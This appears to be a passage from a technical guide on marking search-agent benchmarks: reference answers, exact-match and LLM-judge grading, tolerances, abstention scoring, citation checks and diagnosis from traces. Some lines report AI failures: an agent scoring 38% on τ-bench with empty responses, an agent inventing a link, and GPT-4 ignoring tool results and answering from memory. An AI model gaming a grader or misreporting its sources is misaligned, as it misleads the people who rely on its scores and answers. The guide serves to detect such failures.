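| Computed from an entry that still has Hidalgo | 152 | The count of an agent that missed the change |

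The dated version is reliable, but an agent can pass it without knowing that Paris has a new mayor. The rechecked version tests that knowledge, but a key last reviewed just a month ago marks the correct answer wrong, because the count goes up every month. If the question asked for the year the current mayor first took office, the key would change only when the mayor does, but the question would no longer require arithmetic.

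If nobody has updated the Wikidata entry since the mayor changed, the computed version marks the old name correct and the new one wrong. The program should stop if it finds no current mayor or more than one, as may happen during a handover. That check can't detect an entry that is complete but out of date. The tester can look for such entries by having the program report every change of name, and by checking the office's own website whenever an election has taken place and no change has been reported.

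## Marking the final answer

Even with an up-to-date answer key, a marker has to decide whether the agent's reply matches it. In LangChain's 2023 run, the agent gave Canada's population as 38,630,316 against a reference answer of 38,625,801, a gap of 0.012%. For the question about Dua Lipa's boyfriend, it used the wrong man's age and got 4.67 instead of 4.94, a gap of 5.4%. Most people would accept the first answer and reject the second, but some common markers don't grade them that way.

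| Marker | Canada's population | Boyfriend's age to the power .43 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Rejects | Rejects |
| Within 10% | Accepts | Accepts |
| Within 1% | Accepts | Rejects |
| LangChain's LLM judge | Accepts | Rejects |

### Exact match

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is the same as the reference answer, usually after a program has tidied both. In GAIA, Mialon and colleagues prepare for this in the prompt, which tells the agent to finish with a number without commas or units, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. The marking code, which Hugging Face hosts, then works as follows:

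1. If the agent returned nothing, the code sets its answer to the word "None".
2. If the reference answer is a number, the code deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer and tries to read the rest as a number. The two numbers must be equal. An answer that the code can't read as a number becomes infinity, which normally fails.
3. If the reference answer isn't a number but contains a comma or semicolon, the code treats it as a list. It splits both answers at every comma and semicolon, checks that they have the same number of items, and compares the items in order.
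4. Any other reference answer is text. The code removes spaces, punctuation and capitals from both answers and compares what is left.

This method costs almost nothing, gives the same result every time and rarely accepts a wrong answer. It also allows some formatting errors. For example, GPT-4 got credit for "$89706.00" on a question whose reference answer was 89706.00.

Other harmless differences in format can make a correct answer fail. For the bill from the Prague café, "$8.70" would pass but "€8.70" would fail, because the code doesn't delete euro signs. "18.3 times" would be marked wrong on the question about the two spaceflights. One GAIA question asks for an astronaut's last name and minutes in space, with the reference answer "White; 5876". "White; 5,876" would fail because the comma splits the answer into three items instead of two.

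The answer key also needs the right format. LangChain's set stores Canada's population as "approximately 38,625,801". GAIA's code would parse that as a three-item list beginning with "approximately 38", and would mark an answer wrong even if it gave exactly the right number.

A few unusual reference answers would make the marking code accept blank or nonsense replies. If the answer were a boat called *Infinity*, the code would parse the name as a number and accept any reply it couldn't parse as one. If the answer were "none", an agent that returned nothing would pass. Testers can find such faults in minutes by marking some blank and nonsense answers before the real ones. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) cites a check of this kind on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, in which an agent that gave only empty responses scored 38%.

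### How much tolerance a number needs

A marker with a tolerance accepts numbers close to the reference answer. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, uses an absolute tolerance for some answers and a relative one for others. For a count of 1,374,915 cells, it accepts anything within 50, because equally reasonable ways of filtering the data give slightly different counts. The tolerance for a search question should likewise be just wide enough to cover the spread between acceptable methods or sources.

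For the population of Canada, a tolerance of 1% easily covers the difference between the agent's figure and the reference answer. But Statistics Canada's population clock passed 40 million in June 2023, which is 3.6% above the reference answer, so an agent that used this official source would be marked wrong. Widening the tolerance to 4% would hide the problem, so it would be better to name the source and date in the question.

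The boyfriend question needs a narrower tolerance than the difference in ages suggests. The wrong man was 36 and the right one 41, a difference of 12%, but raising both ages to the power .43 shrinks the difference to 5.4%, since (36 ÷ 41)^.43 is 0.946. For small errors, the percentage error in the result is roughly the percentage error in the age multiplied by the exponent. An age that is wrong by one year therefore changes the result by just over 1%, and the tolerance has to be smaller than that to reject it.

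Even a 1% tolerance is too loose for the question that raises the height of Kendall Jenner's boyfriend to the power .13. The reference height is 77 inches, but any whole number from 72 to 83 would give a result within 1%. For each question, a tester should therefore work out how far the nearest plausible mistake would shift the answer and set the tolerance below that. Asking for the man's name, his height and the final number would be safer still. *SpatialBench* supports answers with several fields and passes them only if every field is right.

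*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) sets a range of accepted answers for each numeric question in a collection of short factual questions that models answer without searching. The older marking instructions required answers to match the reference to the last significant figure. The reference for the longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738, and the new key accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4 after the change.

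Some badly chosen tolerances become apparent only when real answers are marked. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes one that seemed reasonable but was too strict to accept a correct output in a different order.

### Asking a language model to judge

LangChain's *Question Answering* guide argues for using an LLM judge. In its example, an agent answered "11 tennis balls" when the reference answer was "11". Exact match rejects this correct answer, but an LLM judge can accept it as equivalent to the reference.

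Chen and colleagues give their judge the question, the agent's full response and the reference answer. The judge first extracts the final answer from the response and then decides whether it matches the reference answer. They instruct it not to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer. This keeps the judge from rejecting a correct reference answer because of its own factual errors, but the judge will also follow a reference answer that is wrong.

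Testers can combine exact match with an LLM judge. OpenJarvis' *gaia exact* marks GAIA answers by exact match first and uses the judge as a fallback, so the judge's mistakes can affect only answers that exact match didn't settle. The *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) used an LLM judge on GAIA's 103 public text-only questions. Published GAIA scores may therefore differ partly because of the marking method and the choice of questions.

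To find out where their judge was unreliable, Haas and colleagues had it grade each answer ten times at a high temperature, so that its grades could vary. They then read the answers whose grades varied most. Some were correct but added details. Others gave a number close to the reference, such as 180 instead of 200 for the number of stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon classified per hour. Still others hedged or said that the information didn't exist. Marking instructions can settle each of these cases in advance.

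Agreement between judges and people varies considerably from test to test. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FineVerify*, reviewed 200 answers to search questions and disagreed with their judge on one, though with a sample of that size the true rate of disagreement could be nearly 3%. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, the judge matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers.

Agreement between the judge and people was lower, at 88.3%, on the legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026). People marked 72.0% of the answers correct and the judge only 62.1%, mainly because it rejected answers that were right but not specific enough. In *VeriWeb* (2025), people and a judge scored 50 web-research answers from 0 to 10. They agreed well on very good and very bad answers, but the judge was also stricter here on those in between. A judge probably makes fewer mistakes on short answers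 with one correct value.

### What a judge does to a score

An agreement rate doesn't say which way the mistakes push the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that needs two separate rates, the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts:

observed score = accuracy × (right answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (wrong answers accepted)

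Suppose an agent's true accuracy is 90%, and the judge accepts 97% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The observed score is then 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 88.3%. The same judge would give an agent with a true accuracy of 20% a score of 27.4%. It raises scores when true accuracy is below about 77% and lowers them above that, because a weak agent produces many wrong answers that the judge might accept, and a strong one produces many right answers that it might reject.

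The rates used here come from published comparisons of judges with people. In *MKA* (2026), a test on professional tasks, the judge agreed with people on 96.2% of its decisions. It passed 7.1% of the items that people failed and failed 2.1% of those that people passed. The counts published in *Beyond Case Law* imply that its judge accepted 85.0% of right answers and 3.2% of wrong ones. The table shows the scores that judges with these rates would produce.

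| Judge | True accuracy 20% | True accuracy 50% | True accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above (97%, 10%) | 27.4% | 53.5% | 88.3% |
| *MKA* (97.9%, 7.1%) | 25.3% | 52.5% | 88.8% |
| *Beyond Case Law* (85.0%, 3.2%) | 19.6% | 44.1% | 76.8% |

A tester who knows the two rates can reverse the formula:

accuracy = (observed score − wrong answers accepted) ÷ (right answers accepted − wrong answers accepted)

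With the first judge, that gives (0.883 − 0.10) ÷ (0.97 − 0.10) = 0.90. In practice the rates are estimated from a sample that people have marked by hand, so uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected score. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a much weaker judge, narrowing the accuracy estimate to a range of ten points took about 200 hand-marked answers, even with an unlimited number of test questions.

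The correction also assumes that the sample's error rates apply to the agent under test. For example, two agents might both be right 80% of the time. The judge accepts 97% of the right answers from each, but it accepts 5% of the first agent's wrong answers and 20% of the second's, perhaps because the second explains its mistakes more persuasively. Their observed scores would be 78.6% and 81.6%, and the three-point gap would come entirely from the judge's errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises testers to state whether they measured the judge's error rates separately for each model and, if they used one set of rates for all models, to justify that choice. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

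### Answers that are lists

Some questions ask for every item that meets a set of conditions. One question in *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) asks for all countries with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. The dataset has 900 questions, some with a single answer and some with a list. The order of a list doesn't affect the marking, unlike in GAIA.

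Precision is the share of the agent's items that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference items that the agent found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer contains five countries.

| Agent's list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right, none wrong | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| 4 right, 2 wrong | 67% | 80% | 73% |
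| 5 right, 5 wrong | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 5 right, none wrong | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The list padded with guesses includes all five countries here but has the lowest F1. Gupta and colleagues also sort each answer into one of four categories: fully correct, fully incorrect, partially correct, or correct with extraneous answers. The best agent in their January 2026 results, Gemini Deep Research Agent, had an average F1 of 81.90 but got 66.09% of the questions fully correct.

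The measure used can change how models rank. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got 59.41% fully correct and Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 56.56%, but Gemini had the higher F1, 76.86 to 73.24. GPT-5 had more answers with no correct item.

F1 suits a user who can work with an incomplete list. If the agent has to calculate something from the list, such as the countries' combined population, one missing country makes the result wrong, so the fully correct rate is more relevant. The judge's mistakes also affect that rate more, because the judge has to match every item correctly. If it judges each item correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten items of a list right only about 90% of the time.

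Questions with one answer need a separate rule. If an agent answers "Brazil and Italy" when asked who won the 1994 World Cup, it gets a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 67%. Gupta and colleagues count such a reply as a failure because the agent didn't choose one answer.

### Credit for declining

Plain accuracy gives "I couldn't find this" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. *Designing for Doubt* criticizes GAIA and several other agent tests for this. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) notes that developers mostly train search agents the same way, with a reward of one for a right answer and zero for anything else.

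*SimpleQA Verified* has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which simplifies to this:

score = 2 × right answers ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

An agent can still raise this score by guessing. An extra attempt raises the score, on average, whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. An agent scoring 65% would gain from any guess with a better than about one-in-three chance of being right.

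*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses a rule that lets the tester choose how sure an agent should be before it answers. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The table applies both methods to two imaginary agents on 100 questions.

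| | Agent that always answers | Agent that sometimes declines |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 60 / 40 / 0 | 55 / 15 / 30 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| *SimpleQA Verified* score | 60.0% | 64.7% |
| Points at a 50% threshold | 20 | 40 |
| Points at a 75% threshold | −60 | 10 |

The second agent scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a fifth of the credit for a right one. Most people who rely on an agent for figures would set a higher penalty than that. A fair test should state the marking rule in the prompt, because the agent otherwise has no information about the penalty. Another approach is to ask the agent for its confidence in each answer, as Chen and colleagues do, and apply several confidence thresholds afterwards. This works only to the extent that the agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

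The marker also needs a clear definition of declining. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean question set, found that its judge too often graded irrelevant or garbled replies as not attempted, and added examples of such replies to the instructions. Silent runs are also a borderline case. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should, the agent took no critical action but gave no explanation in 17.8% of the runs that called for restraint. The main score counts these runs as failures. Counting them as successes would raise Kimi K2.5's score on paired tasks by 24.1 points. It makes sense to credit a search agent for declining only when it explicitly says it couldn't find the answer, because a blank reply doesn't help the user decide what to do next.

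### Do the cited pages support the answer?

An agent can give a correct final answer but cite a dead link. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) checks both the answer and its sources on 130 web-research tasks, such as choosing furniture within a budget. Each task has its own marking program, built around a tree of yes-or-no checks with an average of 50 nodes. One language-model tool extracts statements and links from the agent's answer, and another compares each statement with the text and a screenshot of the cited page.

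Some checks are critical. If any critical check under a node fails, the node scores zero. If they all pass, the node's score is the average of its non-critical checks, or 1 if it has none. A task counts as a success only if the top node scores 1.

For the question about the two spaceflights, the critical check could be whether the ratio is 18.3, and two non-critical checks could be whether the cited pages support the two durations. An agent that gave the right ratio but only one supporting page would score 50%, while one that answered 18.0 with two supporting pages would score zero. A tester who considers sources essential would make all three checks critical, and then both agents would score zero. No page contains the ratio, so the citation checks can cover only the durations, and the program has to redo the division to check the ratio.

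Agents failed these checks in several ways. Hugging Face's Open Deep Research invented a link to an Amazon product without visiting Amazon. OpenAI's Operator reached the correct page for a fellowship but got a few words of the address wrong. Other answers cited a real page but misreported a price on it, or cited an unrelated page. The best agent in 2025, OpenAI Deep Research, fully succeeded on 28% of the tasks. People succeeded on 54% of a sample of 30 tasks.

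A person repeated 720 of the individual checks and disagreed with the program on 35. A second look showed that the person was wrong in 27 of these and the program in seven. In the remaining case, two sources gave different years. Four of the program's errors occurred because the relevant text was in a collapsed section of the page. Human marks on long answers evidently need checking too, and an agreement rate that treats them all as correct can make an automated judge look less accurate than it is.

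Writing the tasks and the marking programs took at least 1,000 hours, or nearly eight hours per task. For short numerical answers, a marking program that takes less time to write would check that each link opens and that the page contains the figure the agent took from it.

### Runs that crash

Leaving out crashed runs can slightly inflate the score or, worse, cause later answers to be marked against the wrong questions. The first version of LangChain's notebook left out crashed runs but still passed the marker the full answer key. LangChain's code pairs answers with questions by their position in the list, as Supermodel Tools' *ContextQAEvalChain Class* shows for a closely related marker, so each crash moves every later answer up one place.

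If an agent answers nine of the ten questions correctly but crashes on the fourth, the distance from Paris to Boston, the marker compares the fifth answer with the fourth reference answer, the sixth with the fifth, and so on. The first three answers pass, and so does the sixth, because the fifth and sixth questions have the same reference answer. The agent gets four marks instead of nine. The program would stop with an error at the tenth question because there would be no answer left to mark, but a tester who removed the error by shortening the answer key would publish the wrong score.

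This didn't affect the recorded run, which had no crashes. The later version of LangChain's notebook keeps the lists aligned by submitting the error message as the agent's answer. The judge will normally mark that message wrong, but some of LangChain's error messages included the model's last output, so a judge could find a correct answer inside one. Giving every question an identifier and storing "crashed" in a separate field avoids both problems.

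The tester also has to decide how to mark a run that crashes. A crash caused by a network fault is little evidence about the agent, so it is fair to rerun the question, up to a fixed number of times. If the agent itself caused the crash, for example by calling a tool that doesn't exist, the run should count as a failure. Crashes caused by content filters fall somewhere between these two cases, since a user would encounter the filters too.

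*Theoria* (2026), a study of a system for checking reasoning, reports the runs it excluded. Of its runs on 200 problems, nine crashed because of login failures and content filters blocked six, so the results cover the other 185. Readers can use these counts to work out how much the exclusions could matter. If an agent got 150 of the 185 questions right, its score would be 81.1%. The score would fall to 75.0% if the 15 missing runs were all counted as wrong, and rise to 82.5% if they were all counted as right.

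### When the reference answer is wrong

An answer key can be wrong from the start. Zhao and colleagues found 10 faulty items in a sample of 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, even though students had checked the set. Some items had a reference answer that didn't meet all the conditions in the question, and others had more than one answer that did. On the uncorrected sample, an agent that made no mistakes could have scored as low as 95%.

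A method designed to help an agent choose between its own answers was also used to find faulty test items. A model splits the question into separate conditions, looks for evidence on each, and labels each condition supported, not found or contradicted. An item looks suspicious if the reference answer fails a condition or if a different answer meets all of them.

The steps stored with an answer can be wrong too. LangChainDatasets gives the correct answer for 153 to the power .1312, about 1.935, but its reference step calculates 15 to the power .13, which is about 1.422. A marker that compared an agent's tool calls with the reference steps would penalize the agent for doing the correct calculation.

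Errors in the answer key matter more as scores rise. In June 2026, the top entry on the GAIA leaderboard reached 93.36%, which leaves about 20 of the 300 hidden questions marked wrong. A few faulty reference answers could account for a good part of those 20.

Like the review of WebArena, the audit in *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, started with failures. It covered every question that at least one of the strongest models had missed. This method can't find a wrong reference answer that all the models match, so correcting only the faults it finds tends to raise scores. *RealCompanion* (2026) addressed this problem for a set of conversation data by having a model that had played no part in building the set check all 1,533 items. People read the items it flagged and 119 that it hadn't. They found no faulty reference answers among the 119, which suggests that the model missed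 faults in at most about 2.5% of the unflagged items.

A tester can correct a key in five steps:

1. Collect the questions that strong agents miss, starting with those on which several agents give the same "wrong" answer. Add a random sample of the questions they get right.
2. Have a person work out each answer from the sources without seeing the old key or the agents' answers.
3. Sort the items into verified, revised and uncertain, the grouping that *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes in an audit of the exam set Humanity's Last Exam. Leave the uncertain ones out of the main score.
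4. Publish the new key under a new version number, with a list of the changes.
5. Mark every agent's stored answers again. The agents don't need to rerun.

The last step has to include all the agents, because a correction can change their ranking. Suppose two agents score 120 and 118 out of 200, and an audit finds ten faulty items, of which the tester revises seven and removes three. The first agent had matched four of the ten old answers and matches two of the revised ones, so it drops to 118 out of 197. The second had matched one and now matches six, so it rises to 123 out of 197 and ranks first.

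## Reading the trace to find where a run went wrong

A sound answer key identifies the runs that failed. To learn what to repair, a developer has to read their traces.

### What to save from each run

For every step, the harness should save the exact input to the tool, the result exactly as the model received it, any text the model wrote, and the time. The saved result should include error messages and show where the page reader cut off a long page. For the whole run, the harness should save the settings, the submitted answer, and the reason the run ended.

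Web pages are the hardest part of a run to recover later. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which people marked the step that caused the failure. When an agent had used a browser, the annotators had to revisit each website to decide whether the page lacked the information or the agent had missed it. If a page has changed since the run, only a saved copy can show which of these happened.

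Traces can be very long. The runs on GAIA questions in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) averaged about 287,000 tokens, and annotators took 30 to 40 minutes per trace. *TRAIL* uses OpenTelemetry, a standard format that gives every model call and tool call its own record and identifier, so an annotator can attach each error to a particular record.

### From the first wrong step to a tested diagnosis

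A tester can diagnose a failed run in three steps:

1. Read forward from the question and stop at the first step that a careful person with the same information wouldn't have taken.
2. Name the class of error.
3. Correct that step, leave the earlier ones alone, and let the agent continue. If it now reaches the reference answer, the diagnosis is probably right. If it doesn't, look for another error further on.

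A search that finds nothing isn't an error if it was sensible to try. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) treats failed exploration and tentative guesses as normal behaviour, but still finds at least one error in 1,890 of 2,790 traces, or 67.7%.

Seven classes cover most of what a search-and-calculator agent can get wrong.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Planning | Setting out to calculate a growth rate before looking up births and deaths |
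| Query | Searching for a country's population when the question is about its capital |
| Choice of source | Taking a current price from a two-year-old article |
| Reading | Taking a man who dated Dua Lipa until 2019 for her current boyfriend |
| Calculation | Entering 10 hours 41 minutes as 10.41 hours |
| Stopping | Reporting "not found" after one unhelpful search |
| Final wording | Writing "5,876" where exact match requires 5876 |

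Some runs fail because of a fault outside the agent, such as an error from the search service, and these runs need a separate label.

Counting every error in a trace gives different results from counting only the errors that caused failures. Deshpande and colleagues found 841 errors in 148 traces, and 353 of them were formatting errors or failures to follow an instruction, many of which did little harm. Failed requests to outside services were rare, but an agent often couldn't recover from one. The rules for assigning classes also affect the results, as the failure shares in *The Amazing Agent Race* showed. Classifying each failure by the earliest error that affected the answer is a simple rule that two readers can apply in the same way.

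### A worked example: two errors in one run

Suppose an agent gets the earlier question about the first spaceflight to dock with another craft, and how many times as long its commander's next flight lasted. The right answer is 18.3. The agent answers 2.7, and its trace looks like this:

| Step | Tool call | Result | Agent's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search: first docking in space | Gemini 8, commanded by Neil Armstrong | Find its length |
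| 2 | Search: Gemini 8 mission length | "NASA planned a three-day flight" | Gemini 8 lasted 72 hours |
| 3 | Search: Neil Armstrong next spaceflight | Apollo 11 | Find its length |
| 4 | Search: Apollo 11 duration | 8 days, 3 hours, 18 minutes, 35 seconds | 195 hours 18 minutes |
| 5 | Calculator: 195.18 / 72 | 2.7108 | The answer is 2.7 |

The first wrong step is a reading error in the note after the second search, where the agent mistook the planned length for the actual one. To test this diagnosis, the tester replaces the note with a call that opens Gemini 8's Wikipedia page, which gives the length as 10 hours, 41 minutes and 26 seconds. The agent then enters 195.18 / 10.41 and answers 18.7, which is still wrong.

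The second error was already in the original trace, where the agent wrote 18 minutes as 0.18 of an hour. This changed the original ratio by less than 0.002, so the error didn't show after rounding.

| Correction | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Gemini 8's actual length | 18.7 |
| Minutes converted properly | 2.7 |
| Both | 18.3 |

Zhang and colleagues would assign this failure to a single step. They define an error as decisive if correcting it turns a failed run into a successful one, and when there are several such errors, they count the earliest. They also assume that the steps after the correction are adjusted to be right, which makes the misread length the decisive error here. In a real rerun, correcting only the misread length or only the conversion error would still leave the answer wrong. A developer learns more from the real rerun because it exposes the conversion error, which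 would spoil other answers.

Reruns with a correction need to be compared with reruns without one, since an agent may succeed the second time by luck. If it reaches 18.3 in two of five uncorrected reruns, reaching it in three of five corrected reruns is very weak evidence that the correction helped. The harness should also replay the saved results for the earlier steps, so that a change on the web can't affect the outcome.

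### Matching the trace to reference steps

If a test set stores reference steps, a program can compare every trace with them using very little compute. LangChain's agentevals package offers four ways to do this. Strict matching requires the same tool calls in the same order, and unordered matching accepts them in any order. Superset matching requires all the reference calls but allows extra ones. Subset matching allows missing calls but no extra ones. By default, two calls match only if their inputs are identical.

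These rules can mislead, for example on the question about the difference in total points between the 2022 and 2023 Super Bowls. The reference steps are a search for each score, with no calculator call to subtract 43 from 73. All the runs below could end with the right answer, 30.

| Run | Strict | Unordered | Superset | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both searches, subtraction in text | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
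| Both searches in reverse order | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Both searches, then calculator | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 2023 search only, 2022 score from memory | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| One differently worded search that finds both scores | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The agent that uses the calculator, as the set's name suggests it should, fails three of the four comparisons, while the agent that relies on memory for half the evidence passes the comparison meant to check efficiency.

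LangChainDatasets records the step for 153 to the power .1312 as "15**.13", which is a more serious error because an agent that enters the right numbers fails under all four rules. An agent that copies the recorded step passes all four but gets the wrong answer. The dataset also writes some powers with "**" and others with "^", which doesn't mean a power in Python, so entering the recorded step "41^.43" produces an error.

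A tester can catch such faults by running the reference steps and checking that they lead to the reference answer. Here the steps would give 1.42 instead of 1.93 for one question, and two football scores but not the difference between them for the other. The tester would have to repeat the check whenever the answers change, because the steps go out of date too.

Even accurate reference steps don't show whether the agent used what its tools returned. In late 2023, LangChain gave GPT-4 arithmetic tools that deliberately returned unusual results and told it to rely on them. When asked to divide 131,778 by 2, the agent made the correct tool call and got 32,944.5, but answered 65,589 from memory. That answer was wrong even by ordinary arithmetic, which gives 65,889.

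Matching works best when the order of the steps is a requirement, as when an agent must check a refund policy before paying a refund. For search questions, a tester can compare just the tool names, which at least shows how often the agent used the calculator.

### Marking each step

People can judge the steps in a run without requiring a particular sequence of steps. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) contains 485 questions that need several tool calls. In its chat subset of 198 questions, the only tools are Google Search and a Python interpreter.

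An open model, FireFunction-V1, proposed a plan and then worked through the question. At each step, an annotator separately marked the model's thought, its choice of tool and its input to the tool, and rewrote anything wrong. The model then continued from the corrected step. This produced a sequence of steps that led to each answer, and 1,731 step labels.

One question was what Japan's population would be in ten years, based on its birth rate, death rate and population in 2023 and assuming no migration. The model's plan put the calculation before the search, so the annotator reversed the order. The model first tried to search for everything at once, and the annotator replaced its query with a simple one for the birth rate. The result also included the death rate, but the model then tried to search for that separately, so the annotator had it search for the population instead.

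The most serious mistake came next, when the model wrote code that had the population growing by 0.12% a year. The search results gave 6.6 births and 11.7 deaths per 1,000 people, so the population should shrink by 0.51% a year. Python correctly calculated 125.85 million from the model's code and 118.41 million from the annotator's version.

Because the annotator stepped in each time, later labels describe what the model did after getting help and don't show how often it would have reached the right answer alone. The labels also give minor and serious mistakes the same mark. In the Japan example, the annotator's last correction only removed the commas from the final number.

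Marking steps by hand is slow, so Nath and colleagues tested whether models could do part of it. They showed 16 models pairs of steps, one original and one corrected, and asked which was better. A tie earned half a point, so a model that always called a tie would score 50%. The models averaged 67.5%, and the best, o1-preview, scored 80.2%. Models often failed when the two steps differed only in the tool input, which is where a wrong growth rate would appear.

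Models that were better at this also tended to get more final answers right, with a correlation of 0.63. That leaves about 60% of the variation in final scores unexplained, and a model that recognises a better step may still not take it. The models are also old. GPT-4o had the best score on the chat subset, 56.9%. Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Enterprise)*, last updated in July 2025, covers the other 287 questions, which allow 11 tools. o1 has the best score on those, 70.1%.

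### Checking whether the evidence appeared

A third method checks whether the agent ever had the facts it needed, regardless of the steps it took. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demystifying Deep Search* with WebDetective, which pairs 200 questions with a closed copy of Wikipedia. They hid names in the copy so that an agent could discover each link in a chain only from the page before it.

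For example, the chain for "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" runs from Kane to his brother Chad, to Chad's stepmother Nicole, to Nicole's husband Graham. None of these links are in the question, so the agent has to find them itself.

An agent counts as having enough evidence if it visited every page in the chain, or if it could supply the missing links from memory when asked about them separately. It also counts if a judge can answer the question from the pages the agent visited, since there may be other routes to the answer. For a question about which compilation album includes a certain song, the reference chain goes through the single on which the song first appeared, but an agent can also find the album on the band's discography page.

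| Model | Had enough evidence | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 50.5% |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 72.5% | 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0% | 24.0% |

Grok-4 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking had enough evidence for about the same share of questions, but Grok-4 answered more than twice as many correctly. A developer who saw only the final scores might have tried to improve Qwen's search, when its main problem was using the evidence it already had. GPT-5 failed on at least 57 questions for which it had enough evidence.

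Two further checks help explain such failures. The first is to ask the model about a fact alone, which can show that it knows the fact but didn't use it during the run. The second is to give the model only the relevant evidence, which can show that it succeeds without the irrelevant pages from its searches. GPT-5 had the first problem on 18% of the questions for which it had enough evidence, and the second on 33%. Removing irrelevant pages before the model writes its answer might fix the second problem.

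What counts as "enough evidence" is still a judgment. For example, the husband of Kane's brother's stepmother needn't be Kane's father, since the two might be half-brothers or the stepmother might have remarried. The method also depends on a closed collection with known links. On the live web, a tester can do a simpler version by searching the saved results for the figures in the reference steps. In the Gemini 8 run, "10 hours, 41 minutes" never appears, so the agent needed to open a page as well as read more carefully. Even if the figure did appear, that wouldn't prove the agent used it, as GPT-4's division shows.

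### Can a language model find the error?

The runs in Who&When came from teams of agents working on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling them, nearly half an hour per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. In 2025, the best automated method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of runs, while the best for identifying the exact step where the run went wrong was right in only 14.2%.

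Newer results are better but still weak. In *DeFA* (2026), a model that read the traces one step at a time found the exact step where the run went wrong in 22% to 27% of runs, and came within three steps in about 60%. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which uses other traces, the most common of a model's 40 answers was still right only 29.6% of the time. The paper's own method came within five steps in 72.8% of runs. That could save a person time on a run of 100 steps, but on a run of ten steps, a window that wide covers at least six of them.

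A simple guess can do well if errors tend to occur in the same place. *RecordRoute* (2026) trained a model to locate errors, and the model found the exact step in 82.0% of runs on benchmarks it hadn't seen. On unfamiliar agent frameworks it found the step in 49.0% of runs, while always choosing the last step would have scored 49.4%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports scores as a gain over a guess based on position. It also cites the objection that a single labelled step is often ill-defined, which fits the run with two errors above.

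Planting errors avoids some of the disagreement over labels because the cause of each failure is known. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, whose creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than an agent's own.

TRAIL requires finding more than one faulty step, because its traces average nearly six errors each. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on it, along with a system called Sauron. In Sauron, a model makes claims about a trace and cites evidence for each. A separate check then retrieves the cited evidence and rejects any claim the evidence doesn't support. The table covers the 117 GAIA traces.

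| Method | Errors located | Located and correctly classed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one reading (2025) | 55% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one reading (2026) | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Sauron (2026) | 73% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with Sauron (2026) | 77% | 40% |

Results from a single reading of the trace hardly improved between the two years, though the teams may have matched locations slightly differently. Sauron made a much larger difference. But both columns count only how many of the annotated errors a method found and don't penalize false alarms, so a method that flagged every step would locate 100%. On a measure that penalizes wrongly reported classes, Sauron raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by less, from 0.46 to 0.53.

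Price is a stronger argument for using a model. Running Sauron with GPT-5.6 Terra on all 148 TRAIL traces cost $202. Having a person read each trace once would cost about $1,870, at the $12.66 per trace that Deshpande and colleagues paid. A sensible compromise is to have a model list suspicious steps and a person check them against the saved results.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Testers usually read only the traces of failed runs, but a run can also pass despite a mistake or missing evidence. ToolComp's judge accepts numbers within 10% of the reference answer. The model's uncorrected figure for Japan is only 6.3% too high, so an agent that submitted it should pass, even though the calculation treats a shrinking population as growing. In WebDetective, GPT-OSS-120B answered 48 questions correctly but had enough evidence on only 32, so at least 16 of its correct answers lacked full support.

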